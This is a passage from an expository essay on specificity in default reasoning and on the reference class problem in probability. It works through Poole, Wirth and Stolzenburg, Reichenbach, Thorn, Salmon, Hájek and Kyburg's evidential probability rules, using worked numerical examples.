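This makes the relation transitive. If every activation set for beer is also one for wine, and every activation set for wine is also one for vodka, then every activation set for beer is also one for vodka. So CP1 ranks beer as more specific than vodka, as it should.

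Wirth and Stolzenburg also want specificity to carry over when we combine arguments. Squares are a special kind of rectangle and circles a special kind of ellipse, so "a square drawn inside a circle" ought to count as more specific than "a rectangle drawn inside an ellipse". Poole had already noticed that his criterion can violate this. We can restate his example, which uses letters, with two students, Ann and Ben. By Poole's criterion, the argument that Ann is unemployed is more specific than the argument that she has a job, and the same goes for Ben. So the argument that neither has a job should be more specific than the argument that both do. But if Ann is a student and Ben is unemployed, these facts trigger the argument that neither has a job without triggering the argument that both do. So neither combined argument is more specific by Poole's criterion.

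CP1 avoids this inconsistency, but only because all these comparisons are ties under it. The only certain facts are that Ann and Ben are students, and these activate the arguments on both sides. CP1 doesn't even rank the conclusion that Ann is unemployed above the conclusion that she has a job. Wirth and Stolzenburg defend this result, arguing that an intermediate step, such as "Ann is an adult", should not by itself make an argument less specific.

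Poole's verdict on Ann seems better. Whoever wrote that students are typically unemployed probably knew that most students are adults and that most adults have jobs, and meant to record an exception. This reason to trust the narrower default holds even if some students are not adults.

When the link between classes is strict, as with penguins and birds, CP1 and Poole's criterion agree. More generally, if no strict rule has more than one condition, CP1 never reverses a preference given by Wirth and Stolzenburg's tidied-up version of Poole's relation. It can turn a preference into a tie, and it can decide cases that Poole's criterion does not decide.

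Some of those decisions are doubtful. Suppose one argument concludes that Ann is unemployed because she is a student. Another concludes that Ann and Ben both have jobs, because they are students, students are typically adults, and adults typically have jobs. The second argument needs two facts, so CP1 ranks it as more specific, even though Ben's studies have nothing to do with whether Ann has a job. Wirth and Stolzenburg present an example of this form as a success for CP1, since they consider an argument that requires more facts to be more precise. But requiring more facts makes an argument more trustworthy only if those facts are relevant to the disagreement.

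CP1 also takes somewhat less computation, because it involves fewer statements, but the number of sets to check still grows exponentially. In their 2015 paper, Wirth and Stolzenburg introduce a variation, CP2, as a step towards a version that programs could compute efficiently.

### Adding specificity to default logic

Reiter's default logic applies a default whenever its condition holds and its conclusion is consistent with everything else the reasoner believes. It doesn't compare the conditions of different defaults, so it gives the penguin rule no priority. In *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Delgrande and Schaub automate the remedy of writing exceptions into the general rules.

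Toleration, a test from Judea Pearl's System Z, can show which of two conflicting defaults is less specific. A set of rules tolerates a default if a case is possible where the default's condition and conclusion both hold and no rule in the set has an exception. "Birds fly" passes, because a flying bird that isn't a penguin breaks none of the rules. "Penguins don't fly" fails, because a penguin that doesn't fly is a bird that doesn't fly, which is an exception to "birds fly". So "birds fly" is the less specific default.

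System Z applies this test to all the rules at once, which can create priorities between unrelated defaults. If we add the rule that large animals are calm, System Z implies that large animals are normally not penguins. Delgrande and Schaub avoid this by applying the test only to the smallest sets of rules that contain a conflict of specificity. They then identify the defaults that clash and rewrite the less specific ones. For example, "birds fly" becomes "birds fly, if it is consistent to assume that they fly and are not penguins or emus". The result is ordinary default logic, so existing programs can use it. The method leaves conflicts such as the Nixon diamond unchanged.

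The method also works when one default conflicts with two others together. Suppose that Ann normally doesn't cook on weekdays, Ben normally doesn't cook on holidays, and on a weekday that is a holiday one of them normally cooks. The last default is compatible with either of the others but not with both. After the rewriting, a reasoner can apply at most one of the two general defaults on such a day. The main drawback is that the number of conflicting sets can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

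Another remedy is to rank the rules without changing them. A reasoner can then find the highest-ranked default that only one of two extensions applies, and prefer that extension. Rintanen, in *On Specificity in Default Logic*, derives the ranking from the requirement that we draw a default's conclusion when its condition is all we know about a case. He shows that this approach reproduces an established method for inheritance networks in which all the links between classes are defaults.

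Outside such networks, the ranking can be too weak. Suppose that small fliers normally perch on branches, and that Tweety is a small penguin. Rintanen's method ranks "penguins don't fly" above "birds fly", but it doesn't rank the perching default, which never applies to something known only to be a penguin. In the extension where Tweety flies, he also perches. If we put the perching default at the top of the ranking, this extension is preferred, so we can't conclude that Tweety doesn't fly.

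Adding more priorities would fix this case, but Rintanen also describes two cases that no fixed ranking can handle together. Suppose we know that Ann is a student, and that if she has a job, then Tweety is a penguin. We should conclude that Ann has no job. The rival extension applies the penguin default, since in it Ann has a job and Tweety is a penguin that doesn't fly. To reject it, we have to rank the student default above the penguin default. Now suppose instead that we know Tweety is a penguin, and that if he flies, then Ann is a student. By the same reasoning, we have to rank the penguin default above the student default, which contradicts the first ranking.

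Rintanen traces the problem to facts of the form "if this, then that", which can make one default relevant to another in one case but not in another. He hopes a fixed ranking can work for a wide class of rules if the facts of a case are plain statements such as "Ann is a student". Systems like Simari and Loui's do not need a fixed ranking because they compare the arguments themselves.

### When other principles compete with specificity

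Poole points out that the more specific explanation isn't always better. For example, a program that learns from observations should look for the most general theory that explains them, within some constraints. A theory that merely listed the observations would be very specific, but it would predict nothing new.

In law, specificity competes with rank (*lex superior*) and recency (*lex posterior*). Suppose an old town bylaw allows cycling on a lakeside path, and a later national act bans all vehicles from lakesides. The bylaw is more specific, but the act is later and comes from a higher authority. The usual reason to prefer the narrower rule is also missing, since the council could not have intended an exception to an act that did not yet exist.

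Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, who study legal argument, treat the principles for ranking rules as defeasible rules too. A lawyer can argue that the bylaw prevails because it is more specific, another can reply that the act prevails because it ranks higher, and both can argue about which principle takes precedence. If the legal system puts rank first, cycling is banned. If the permission to cycle came from an earlier national act instead of a bylaw, the two rules would have equal rank, and cycling would be legal under the traditional maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one.

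## Reichenbach's rule of the narrowest reference class

The usual reason to trust a narrower default is that its author probably meant to record an exception, but that reason doesn't apply to statistics. A clerk who counts deaths among people with diabetes isn't recording an exception, and would get the same count if nobody had ever counted deaths in the wider population. Trusting the narrower figure more requires a different reason.

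The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In one of Venn's examples, we want to know whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), will live to sixty-one. The records for Englishmen of fifty suggest a different answer from the records for people with consumption.

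### Reichenbach's answer

Hans Reichenbach held that a probability is always a frequency in some class. In the chapter "Probability and Induction" of *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he points out that one throw of a die cannot show whether the probability of getting something other than a 1 is 5/6. A 1 can come up even if the probability is 5/6, and another number can come up even if it is only 1/6. For a single throw we can only make what Reichenbach calls a posit, which means acting as if the most probable outcome will happen without claiming that it will. The frequency gives the posit its weight, which a gambler can use to judge how much the bet is worth.

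Reichenbach considers the objection that when a friend is ill, we want to know about the friend and not about other people with the same disease. He replies that someone who always acts on the frequencies will be right more often in the long run than someone who doesn't. This holds even for events that happen only once, because a person's decisions about letters, trams and illnesses together form one long series.

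A long-run frequency depends on the class in which we count. Reichenbach imagines a man of forty with tuberculosis. We could use the death rate among men of forty, among people with tuberculosis, or in many other classes. His rule is to "take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics," which here is men of forty with tuberculosis. A cautious doctor will also take an X-ray and use the death rate among patients whose X-rays look similar. The doctor can ignore traits that don't change the rate, such as the first letter of the patient's name.

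Reichenbach gives his reason in a footnote. Suppose an event happens in half the cases in a class, so that always betting on it succeeds 50% of the time. If the class can be split into two equal parts, with the event happening in 1/4 of the cases in the first and 3/4 in the second, then betting against the event in the first part and on it in the second succeeds 75% of the time.

Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* remarks that Reichenbach and other supporters of the rule have taken little care to argue for it because it seems so plausible. The footnote does contain an argument, but counting successful bets can miss the benefit of a narrower class. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 patients die, and that we can divide them into 200 with a death rate of 40% and 800 with a death rate of 27.5%. With or without the division, we would bet that every patient survives and win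 700 bets. An insurer setting a price for each patient would still want to know the two rates.

### Why the narrower figure is more accurate on average

Squared error is one measure that reflects such improvements. Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. The squared error of a forecast is the square of the difference between the forecast and Y, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

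Let m be the death rate in the whole group and p the death rate in the patient's own subgroup. The error of the coarse forecast m has two parts:

Y − m = (Y − p) + (p − m)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all the patients gives:

average of (Y − m)² = average of (Y − p)² + average of (p − m)² + 2 × average of (Y − p)(p − m)

The last term is zero because, within any one subgroup, p − m is the same for every patient and Y − p averages to zero, since p is the subgroup's average. So the squared error of the coarse forecast equals the squared error of the fine forecast plus the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. This gap is never negative, so the fine forecast is never worse on average, and it is better whenever the subgroups have different rates.

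Suppose that 1,000 patients have a death rate of 30%. They consist of 200 high-risk patients with a death rate of 70% and 800 low-risk patients with a death rate of 20%. There are four possible results for a patient:

| Patients | Number | Squared error using 30% | Squared error using the subgroup's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, died | 140 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| High-risk, survived | 60 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
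| Low-risk, died | 160 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Low-risk, survived | 640 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Average over all 1,000 | | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The difference of 0.04 is the mean squared gap between the forecasts. They differ by 0.4 for a fifth of the patients and by 0.1 for the rest, so the mean is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.04.

The narrower figure is less accurate than 30% for 220 of the patients, namely the high-risk patients who survived and the low-risk patients who died. This is no reason for a doctor to use 30%, because nobody can tell in advance which patients these will be.

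The narrower figure can also be less accurate for some patients, and a better-informed doctor could detect this. Suppose the 200 high-risk patients consist of 160 severe cases with a death rate of 80% and 40 mild cases with a death rate of 30%. For the mild cases, the figure for the whole hospital is exactly right, and the figure for high-risk patients is 40 percentage points too high. The high-risk figure is still more accurate for the 200 patients taken together.

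### Thorn's more general result

Thorn proves a similar result for every proper scoring rule, so the advantage of narrower classes doesn't depend on choosing squared error. A scoring rule is a measure of accuracy, and it is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating a probability they don't believe. Squared error is proper, but absolute error is not. If 20% of a group will die, a forecaster who says 20% for everyone has an average absolute error of 0.32, while one who says 0% has an average of only 0.20, so forecasters can improve their scores by exaggerating.

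Thorn imagines a population divided into the smallest categories that a forecaster can tell apart. He calls a forecasting policy principled if it gives the same probability to any two individuals in the same category, which excludes an oracle that knows who will die. Under any proper scoring rule, no principled policy has a better total score than one that gives each individual the frequency in their own category, because that frequency is the best single number to give everybody in the category. Thorn extends the result to individuals whom the forecaster can place only in a broader class made up of several categories.

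Some cases matter more than others, so one might accept a worse total in return for better forecasts about the important cases. Thorn replies that the result holds within each category separately. If the forecaster can recognise the important cases, those cases already form their own categories, and the frequency within each category is still the best forecast for it.

These results depend on three conditions.

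- **The frequencies are known.** The rates of 70% and 20% are the actual rates among the patients whose outcomes the doctor is forecasting. A real hospital has only the rates among its earlier patients, and if a class contains few of them, its recorded rate may be a long way off.
- **The classes are nested.** Each subgroup lies entirely inside the larger group, which is why p − m is constant within a subgroup. The theorem doesn't rank classes that merely overlap, such as people with diabetes and marathon runners, and Reichenbach's advice in such cases was to make no judgement.
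- **The accuracy is an average over cases.** The calculation covers all the patients in their actual proportions. If a clinic happened to receive only the 40 mild cases, and its doctor knew only that they were high-risk, 30% would be a better forecast for them than 70%.

### Classes built to give an answer

A class can be narrow because somebody constructed it to produce a particular result. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher of probability, was the first to notice the problem, in 1961. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* illustrates it with a dachshund called Flint. Suppose there are 100 dachshunds and 70 of them will live at least twelve years. Now consider the class of Flint and all the dachshunds that will die before they are twelve. If Flint is one of the short-lived dogs, the class has 30 members and none of them reaches twelve. If he isn't, it has 31 members and only he does. Either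 way, at most 1/31 of the class, or about 3%, reaches twelve. This class is narrower than the class of dachshunds, so Reichenbach's rule seems to imply that Flint will almost certainly die before twelve.

The theorem about averages still holds here. A forecast that gives every dog in this class a 3% chance of reaching twelve is nearly right for 30 of them. But those 30 are in the class because they die young, so nobody needs a forecast for them. Flint, the only dog whose lifespan is in question, is in the class for a different reason.

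Kyburg and Pollock responded by allowing only properties that support generalising to new cases, which they call projectable. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, gives a similar answer for statistical explanations, which must also take account of the specific class a case belongs to. He argues that these explanations must use lawlike generalisations, and that the predicates in the proposed counterexamples are unsuitable for such laws.

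Thorn objects that nobody had said what makes a property projectable, so the requirement served mainly to rule out counterexamples as they appeared. He starts from the assumption behind direct inference, that the individual is as likely to have the property as a randomly chosen member of the class. We can work out the 3% only by treating Flint separately from the other dogs, and what we know about him differs from what we know about them. Thorn therefore excludes any statistic that we can work out only by singling out a part of the class that contains the individual and that we know differs from the rest in a relevant way.

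Broad classes can mislead us too. In another of Thorn's examples, adapted from Pollock, we know that at least 90% of birds can fly and that there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, but we have no idea whether sea tortoises can fly. So at least 9/11, or about 82%, of birds and sea tortoises combined can fly. If this combined class is the narrowest one with reliable statistics that contains Herman the sea tortoise, Reichenbach's rule implies that Herman can probably fly. Thorn blocks this conclusion because the figure comes from the birds, and we know that Herman isn't one.

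### The class with one member

The narrowest class that Flint belongs to contains only Flint. The fraction of its dogs that reach twelve is either 0 or 1, so if we always had to use the narrowest class, every probability would be 0 or 1. Reichenbach's rule avoids this because it only uses classes we have statistics for, and we have none for this class until Flint dies. Reichenbach accepts that, according to the classical view of causes, probabilities approach 0 or 1 as classes become narrower. Quantum mechanics sets a limit short of certainty, but in practice we have to stop long before reaching it. When the question is about a fixed mathematical quantity, using the one-member class corresponds to calculating the answer exactly, which may take too much computation.

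Thorn offers a solution that doesn't require us to ignore the one-member class. He asks what frequency we should expect in a class we haven't examined. Suppose that two of four balls are red and somebody has put two of the four in a bag. Of the six possible pairs, one has two red balls, four have one, and one has none, so the expected proportion of red balls in the bag is 1/2, the same as among all four. The same is true of groups of any size, including one. If we know nothing special about Flint, the expected frequency in the class containing only Flint is therefore 70%, and preferring the narrowest class gives the same answer as using the figure for dachshunds.

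### What counts as reliable

Reichenbach does not say how much evidence makes a statistic reliable. Suppose a hospital has records of only twelve patients whose X-rays resemble our patient's. If the true death rate for such patients is 50%, a group of twelve will have four or fewer deaths, or eight or more, nearly 40% of the time. The doctor has to choose between the rate among these twelve and the rate among hundreds of forty-year-old men with tuberculosis. Any fixed minimum number of patients would make the forecast jump when one more patient brought the group up to that number.

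According to *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn 2019), the usual view now is that we should use the most specific class for which we can make a warranted and relatively precise judgement of the frequency. This is more informative than Reichenbach's "reliable", but it leaves open how precise the judgement must be.

A narrower class can also matter when we know only a little about it. In an example that Thorn adapts from Stone, 51% of all the balls in a company's urns are red, and one ball is in an urn with 100 balls. If we know nothing else, the probability that this ball is red is 51%. Then we inspect the urn under lighting that reveals only which balls are white, and we count 49 white ones. At most 51 of its balls can be red, and there may be fewer. We don't have a precise frequency for the urn, but Thorn argues that 51% is no longer a reasonable probability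 for the ball being red.

He proposes comparing the narrower class with an arbitrary subset of the same size. If we know no more about the proportion of red balls in this urn than we would about any 100 balls from the company's urns, we keep using the broader figure. Once we know more, we can't use the broader figure directly, but the test doesn't determine which figure should replace it.

### Salmon's broadest homogeneous class

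The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1971 using the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous for an outcome if no relevant way of dividing it produces parts with different rates of that outcome. If the 800 low-risk patients have a death rate of 20% whether they are men or women, smokers or non-smokers, and so on, the doctor should use all 800 records for a low-risk woman, not just the women's.

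Salmon's rule usually agrees with Reichenbach's, though it sounds like the opposite. If the class of all 1,000 patients contains subgroups with rates of 70% and 20%, it isn't homogeneous, so the doctor should use a subgroup under Salmon's rule too. The rules differ when dividing a class doesn't change the rate, and in that case the theorem supports Salmon's. Dividing the patients by sex would leave the gap between the two forecasts at zero, so a forecast from the narrower class would be no more accurate even if we knew its rate exactly. In practice we would have to estimate that rate from fewer patients, so the forecast would probably be less accurate.

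Salmon's rule avoids the word "reliable", but it is hard to establish that a class is homogeneous. In a deterministic world, only classes with rates of 0 or 1 are strictly homogeneous. A doctor has to settle for a class she doesn't know how to divide further. Thorn also notes that Salmon defined reference classes as infinite sequences of events in time, and sees no obvious way to apply this definition to a population without such an order, like all dachshunds.

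Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, criticises Salmon's approach as an account of explanation. A fact can help us predict an event without explaining it, as a falling barometer helps us predict a storm but doesn't cause it. Fetzer would choose reference classes by causally relevant facts, and replace long-run frequencies with the tendency of a single set-up to produce an outcome. This distinction between prediction and explanation matters if we want to know why the patient died, but a doctor who only wants a forecast can use facts that predict the outcome without causing it.

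### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

Philosophers often treat the reference class problem as a fatal objection to defining probability as frequency. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that versions of the other main accounts of probability have the same problem.

- On the classical account, a probability is the proportion of equally possible cases in which something happens, so the answer depends on how we divide up the cases. If we toss a coin twice, the probability of two heads is 1/4 if the cases are the four sequences, but 1/3 if they are "no heads", "one head" and "two heads".
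- On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim. The patient's age supports one probability of death, and his age and diagnosis together support another.
- On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and we have to say what the set-up is. "A throw of this die" and "a throw of this die from this height, with this spin" may have different tendencies.
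- On the subjective account, a probability is somebody's degree of belief. If beliefs must match known frequencies, we have to ask which frequencies.

Some versions of these accounts escape the problem. For example, a subjectivist can accept any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another. But then a doctor who knows the hospital's death rates could assign any probability to the patient's death. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why probability should guide what we believe or do.

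Thorn shows that the logical account can't justify preferring narrower classes just by appealing to the principle, associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that we should use all our evidence. Suppose we know that 60% of a class have some property, that 90% of a subclass do, and that an individual belongs to the subclass. Under Carnap's principle, our probability for the individual should be whatever we would have assigned in advance on the supposition that all of this was true. We need a further argument, such as the one about average accuracy, to show that this probability must be 90%.

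Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is which of a patient's many probabilities of death is the real one. He thinks we can dissolve it by accepting that every probability is conditional, so that a patient has different probabilities of death given different descriptions, but no unconditional probability of death. Reichenbach could mostly agree, since for him a probability belongs to a class and the weight of a prediction about one person depends on what we know. The epistemological problem is which conditional probability we should act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains.

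Thorn is less worried by this. He says that people who present the problem as decisive against direct inference usually only describe it, and that Hájek's scepticism about direct inference depends on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. He also thinks that when there is no narrowest class with usable statistics, we can follow Reichenbach and suspend judgement, although this is sometimes more cautious than necessary.

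## Kyburg's rules for conflicting statistics

Reichenbach left open when a statistic is reliable enough to use, and Henry Kyburg addressed this by treating statistics as ranges. Suppose the hospital has records of only twelve patients whose X-rays resemble our patient's, and six of them died. A standard 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that gives a range containing the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from 0.21 to 0.79. If 30% of 500 patients in a broader group died, the interval for that group is much narrower, from 0.26 to 0.34.

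The interval for the twelve patients contains the broader group's interval of 0.26 to 0.34, so we have no reason to doubt the broader group's figure, and Kyburg would use it. If the hospital had seen sixty such patients and thirty had died, their interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.63. That conflicts with the broader group's interval, so Kyburg would use the interval for the narrower group instead.

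Kyburg published the first version of his theory of evidential probability in 1961 and revised it for decades. "Evidential Probability", a chapter in Kyburg and Teng's *Uncertain Inference* (2001), describes two ideas behind the theory: probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world, and the probability of a particular event should depend on everything we know about it.

### Intervals that depend on what we know

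A statistical statement in Kyburg's system gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the proportion of a reference class that has some property. Teng and Wheeler, in *Robustness of Evidential Probability*, write this as %x(τ(x), ρ(x), [l, u]), where ρ picks out the reference class and τ the property. For example, between 43% and 51% of the balls drawn from an urn might be white. A body of knowledge contains such statements, along with facts about which individuals belong to which classes and which classes are subsets of others. The evidential probability of a claim is the interval that the rules produce from that body of knowledge.

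*An Evidential Probability Shell* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 1990), the manual for a program that applies the rules, uses Tweety as an example. The program has a sample of 100,000 birds, of which 90,000 fly, and a sample of 1,000 penguins, of which one flies. Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program assigns a probability of [0.898, 0.902] that he flies, at 95% confidence. Given that he is also a penguin, the probability falls to [0.000, 0.005]. The penguin interval is wider at 99% confidence and narrower at 51%, so whether two statistics contradict each other depends partly on the choice of confidence level.

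Two people with the same body of knowledge should have the same probability interval. *In Defence of Intervals* (Kyburg 1988) explains what an interval means by saying which bets it rules out. If the probability that a ball is red is [0.6, 0.7], nobody should pay more than 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is red, or sell such a ticket for less than 60 cents. Kyburg sees no grounds for calling a bet between those prices irrational.

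The rules can also use statistics about a differently worded claim, as long as we know that the two claims are either both true or both false. If I bet on a baseball team, I win the bet exactly when the team wins, so I can use the team's record to find the probability that I win. Kyburg argues that every claim is equivalent to some claim with relevant statistics, although in the worst case all we know is that the proportion lies between 0 and 1.

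### Richness, specificity and strength

Two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other. For example, [0.05, 0.06] conflicts with [0.10, 0.14], and [0.4, 0.8] conflicts with [0.3, 0.7] even though they share the range from 0.4 to 0.7. We can't just keep the shared range, because the intervals describe different classes, such as home games and games with a certain batter, and their rates can differ. If two surveys had measured the same class, its rate would have to lie in both intervals.

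Teng and Wheeler state three rules, which we apply in order.

- **Richness.** If two statistics conflict, and one comes from a full joint distribution while the other comes from a marginal distribution, ignore the marginal one. A marginal distribution describes one variable on its own, and a joint distribution describes several together.
- **Specificity.** If two of the remaining statistics conflict, and we know that one reference class lies inside the other, ignore the statistic for the broader class.
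- **Strength.** Call a group of the remaining statistics closed if it includes every remaining statistic that conflicts with one of its members. The cover of a group is the shortest interval that contains all its intervals. The probability is the shortest cover of any closed group.

Strength is also called precision. Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008) give the same three rules in the same order in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, and call strength controversial. They define conflict slightly differently, counting an interval as conflicting with itself for technical reasons.

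Suppose we want the probability that a certain driver will have an accident this year. We know that the driver is young, lives in a small town that counts as urban, and belongs to these classes (the figures are invented):

| Class | Accident rate |
|---|---|
| All drivers | [0.05, 0.06] |
| Young urban drivers | [0.10, 0.14] |
| Young urban drivers in this town | [0.02, 0.40] |

Richness has no effect here because there are no joint distributions. The figures for all drivers and for young urban drivers conflict, so by specificity we ignore the figure for all drivers, the broader class. The town is the narrowest class, but its interval contains both of the others, so it conflicts with neither.

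Two statistics remain. Each forms a closed group on its own, with covers [0.10, 0.14] and [0.02, 0.40], and together they form a closed group with cover [0.02, 0.40]. The probability is the narrowest of these covers, [0.10, 0.14].

Now suppose we learn that the driver delivers parcels by van, and that the accident rate for van drivers is [0.20, 0.30]. This conflicts with the rate for young urban drivers, and neither class contains the other. Any closed group that includes one of these statistics must now include the other, and their cover is [0.10, 0.30]. The town's statistic is still a closed group on its own, but its interval is longer than this cover, so the probability is [0.10, 0.30].

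The order of the rules matters. If we had taken covers before applying specificity, the figure for all drivers would have widened the interval to [0.05, 0.30].

The cover is a cautious answer, a range consistent with both statistics, but it does not bound the rate among young urban drivers who drive vans. That rate could be 50% if youth and vans are a particularly bad combination, or 1% if only the most careful young drivers get van-driving jobs. The cover also includes 0.17, which neither class can have as its rate.

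### Why joint distributions come first

Richness deals with conflicts that specificity cannot settle. Suppose urn A holds 90 white balls and 10 black ones, and urn B holds 1 white ball and 9 black ones. Somebody tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and then draws a ball from it at random. Of the 110 balls, 91 are white, so if we look only at the balls, the probability of white is about 0.83. But in 200 draws we expect 100 from each urn, with 90 white balls from A and 10 from B, so the probability should be 0.50.

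The figure of 0.83 is based only on the balls and doesn't account for how the urn is chosen, while 0.50 is based on the joint distribution of urns and balls. The specificity rule can't resolve the conflict because neither reference class can be a subclass of the other. One is a set of balls, and the other is a set of pairs, each with an urn and a ball. The richness rule favors 0.50 because it comes from the joint distribution.

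Pairs are also useful when we have no joint distribution. In one of Kyburg's examples, 70% to 80% of the balls in an urn are not red, and 40% to 60% are light, meaning they weigh less than half a kilogram. We want the probability that ball 17 is both not red and light. Kyburg looks at all pairs of balls from the urn. The first ball is not red and the second is light in 28% to 48% of them, since 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The pair we care about is ball 17 with itself, but if we know nothing special about such pairs, Kyburg uses the range for all pairs.

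He denies that this assumes colour and weight are independent, because it only counts pairs. But the answer is the same as if we had assumed independence. If we then learn that non-red balls are rarely light, this information about the joint distribution replaces the figure for pairs.

### From the early rules to the cover

In *The Reference Class*, Kyburg (1983) admitted that his 1974 system had made it hard to be sure, in practice, that one had found the right class. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui 2013), first presented at a workshop in 1986, describes the rules that followed. We pick the most precise statistic that beats every statistic it conflicts with, and one statistic beats another mainly by coming from a subclass of the other's reference class.

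Under this rule, a statistic can still affect the answer after a more specific one has overridden it. The manual for Kyburg's program contains an example with three unnamed classes, restated here with mushrooms. Suppose we find a small brown mushroom in a certain wood. Between 10% and 20% of brown mushrooms are edible, as are 15% to 45% of small brown mushrooms and 30% to 40% of mushrooms from that wood. The statistic for small brown mushrooms overrides the one for brown mushrooms because small brown mushrooms are a subclass. The statistic for the wood is more precise than the one for small brown mushrooms, but it conflicts with the one for brown mushrooms and cannot override it, because neither class contains the other. The program therefore returns [0.15, 0.45]. Under the later rules, specificity first removes the statistic for brown mushrooms, and the answer is [0.30, 0.40].

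The early rules often gave no useful answer. Suppose the New York Mets win between 40% and 80% of their home games, and between 30% and 70% of the games in which Keith Hernandez bats. Neither statistic takes precedence, so we can use neither for a home game in which Hernandez bats. If no other reference class helps, the probability is [0, 1].

Loui suggested constructing a new class for such cases. Take every pair that consists of one home game and one Hernandez game, and keep only the pairs in which both games had the same result. If the Mets win a fraction x of home games and y of Hernandez games, the proportion of these pairs that are two wins is

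xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy).

With x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, this is 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. The new class counts as more specific than both originals, unless we have joint information that contradicts it. Two signs that the Mets will win therefore combine into a stronger one.

The formula behaves strangely for rare events. For young urban drivers and van drivers it gives [0.03, 0.07]. Both groups have more accidents than drivers in general, but the combined figure is close to the general rate of [0.05, 0.06]. The formula treats a rate of 50% as neutral, so two rates below 50% always push each other down, even if both are unusually high for the event in question. (Methods that produce a single number can start from the general rate instead.)

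Kyburg supported Loui's approach for some years. While writing the program, he and Bülent Murtezaoğlu found clear counterexamples to it and changed their minds about applying it generally. Kyburg presented a new set of rules in *Evidential Probability* (1991). *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg 2013), a 1991 conference paper that later appeared online, describes his new rule for unresolved conflicts, which is to take the narrowest cover that conflicts with none of the relevant intervals.

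### When vague statistics widen the answer

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg noticed that this rule lets vague statistics weaken the conclusion too much. They imagine a hungry agent with some berries that are red, soft, from a certain region and picked on a rainy day. It has these statistics on how many berries of each kind are good to eat:

| Class | Good to eat |
|---|---|
| Red berries | [0.70, 0.90] |
| Berries from this region | [0.70, 0.75] |
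| Berries picked on rainy days | [0.30, 0.50] |
| Soft berries | [0.35, 0.45] |

None of the classes is known to contain another. The statistics for the region and for soft berries are the most precise, and their cover is [0.35, 0.75], but this conflicts with the statistics for red berries and for rainy days, which extend beyond it on either side. Kyburg's rule therefore returns [0.30, 0.90]. The agent would have had a more precise answer without the statistics for red berries and rainy days, even though they agree with the more precise ones.

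The modified procedure selects the narrowest interval and ignores every other interval that contains it. It repeats this with the remaining intervals until none are left, then takes the cover of the selected intervals. Here it selects the interval for the region, ignoring the one for red berries, and then selects the interval for soft berries, ignoring the one for rainy days. The answer is [0.35, 0.75].

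The effect can be larger. For the intervals [0.3, 0.4], [0.0, 0.5], [0.4, 0.7] and [0.4, 1.0], Kyburg's rule returns [0, 1], which rules out no value, while the modified procedure returns [0.3, 0.7]. The two procedures agree when no intervals conflict or when no interval lies inside another, as with the young urban drivers and the van drivers.

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg acknowledge that their procedure does not fit easily with the aim of using all the available information. They defend it by imagining, for each selected interval, an agent who has seen only that interval and the wider ones around it. The cover is the range on which all these agents could agree. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg concede that the agents might change their minds if they saw each other's evidence.

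Teng and Wheeler's strength rule does not include the modification, so it is more cautious. Each of the four berry statistics conflicts with two of the others, so the only closed group contains all of them, and the probability is again [0.30, 0.90]. The choice between the two rules depends on whether a vague statistic that agrees with a precise one adds anything. If the vague interval merely reflects a small sample, it seems wrong to let it widen the answer. But the rate might differ on rainy days, and a true rate of 0.30 on such days would lie inside the interval that the modified procedure ignores.

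### Small changes and large jumps

Kyburg discusses the objection that tiny changes in the data can make a probability jump. In an example close to his, 49.9% to 50.2% of zinc balls are red, as are 49.9% to 50.1% of heavy balls. The second interval lies inside the first, so a heavy zinc ball is red with probability [0.499, 0.501]. If instead 49.8% to 50.0% of zinc balls were red, the statistics would conflict. Under the 1988 rules we would then have to fall back on heavy zinc balls, about which we know nothing, and the probability would jump to [0, 1].

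Kyburg replied that rounding to two decimal places removes the conflict. If we need three places, he thought, the conflict is a useful warning that we should look for more direct evidence. The cover rule has since made this case harmless, because the probability would only move to [0.498, 0.501].

But specificity can still cause jumps. In the X-ray example, suppose half the patients in the narrow group die. If the group has sixteen patients, its interval is [0.25, 0.75], which contains the broader group's [0.26, 0.34], so we use the broader group's interval. If it has twenty, its interval is [0.27, 0.73], which conflicts with the broader group's, so we have to use the narrow group's. Adding four patients therefore replaces a fairly precise probability with a vague one. Kyburg's rules still produce the kind of jump that a minimum sample size would cause, but where it occurs depends on how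 much the two groups seem to differ.

### The dispute with Bayesians

Bayesians assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them by conditioning, so the new probability of a claim is its old probability given what we have learned. Teng and Wheeler describe a long history of clashes between Bayesian methods and evidential probability, with Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld among the main contributors.

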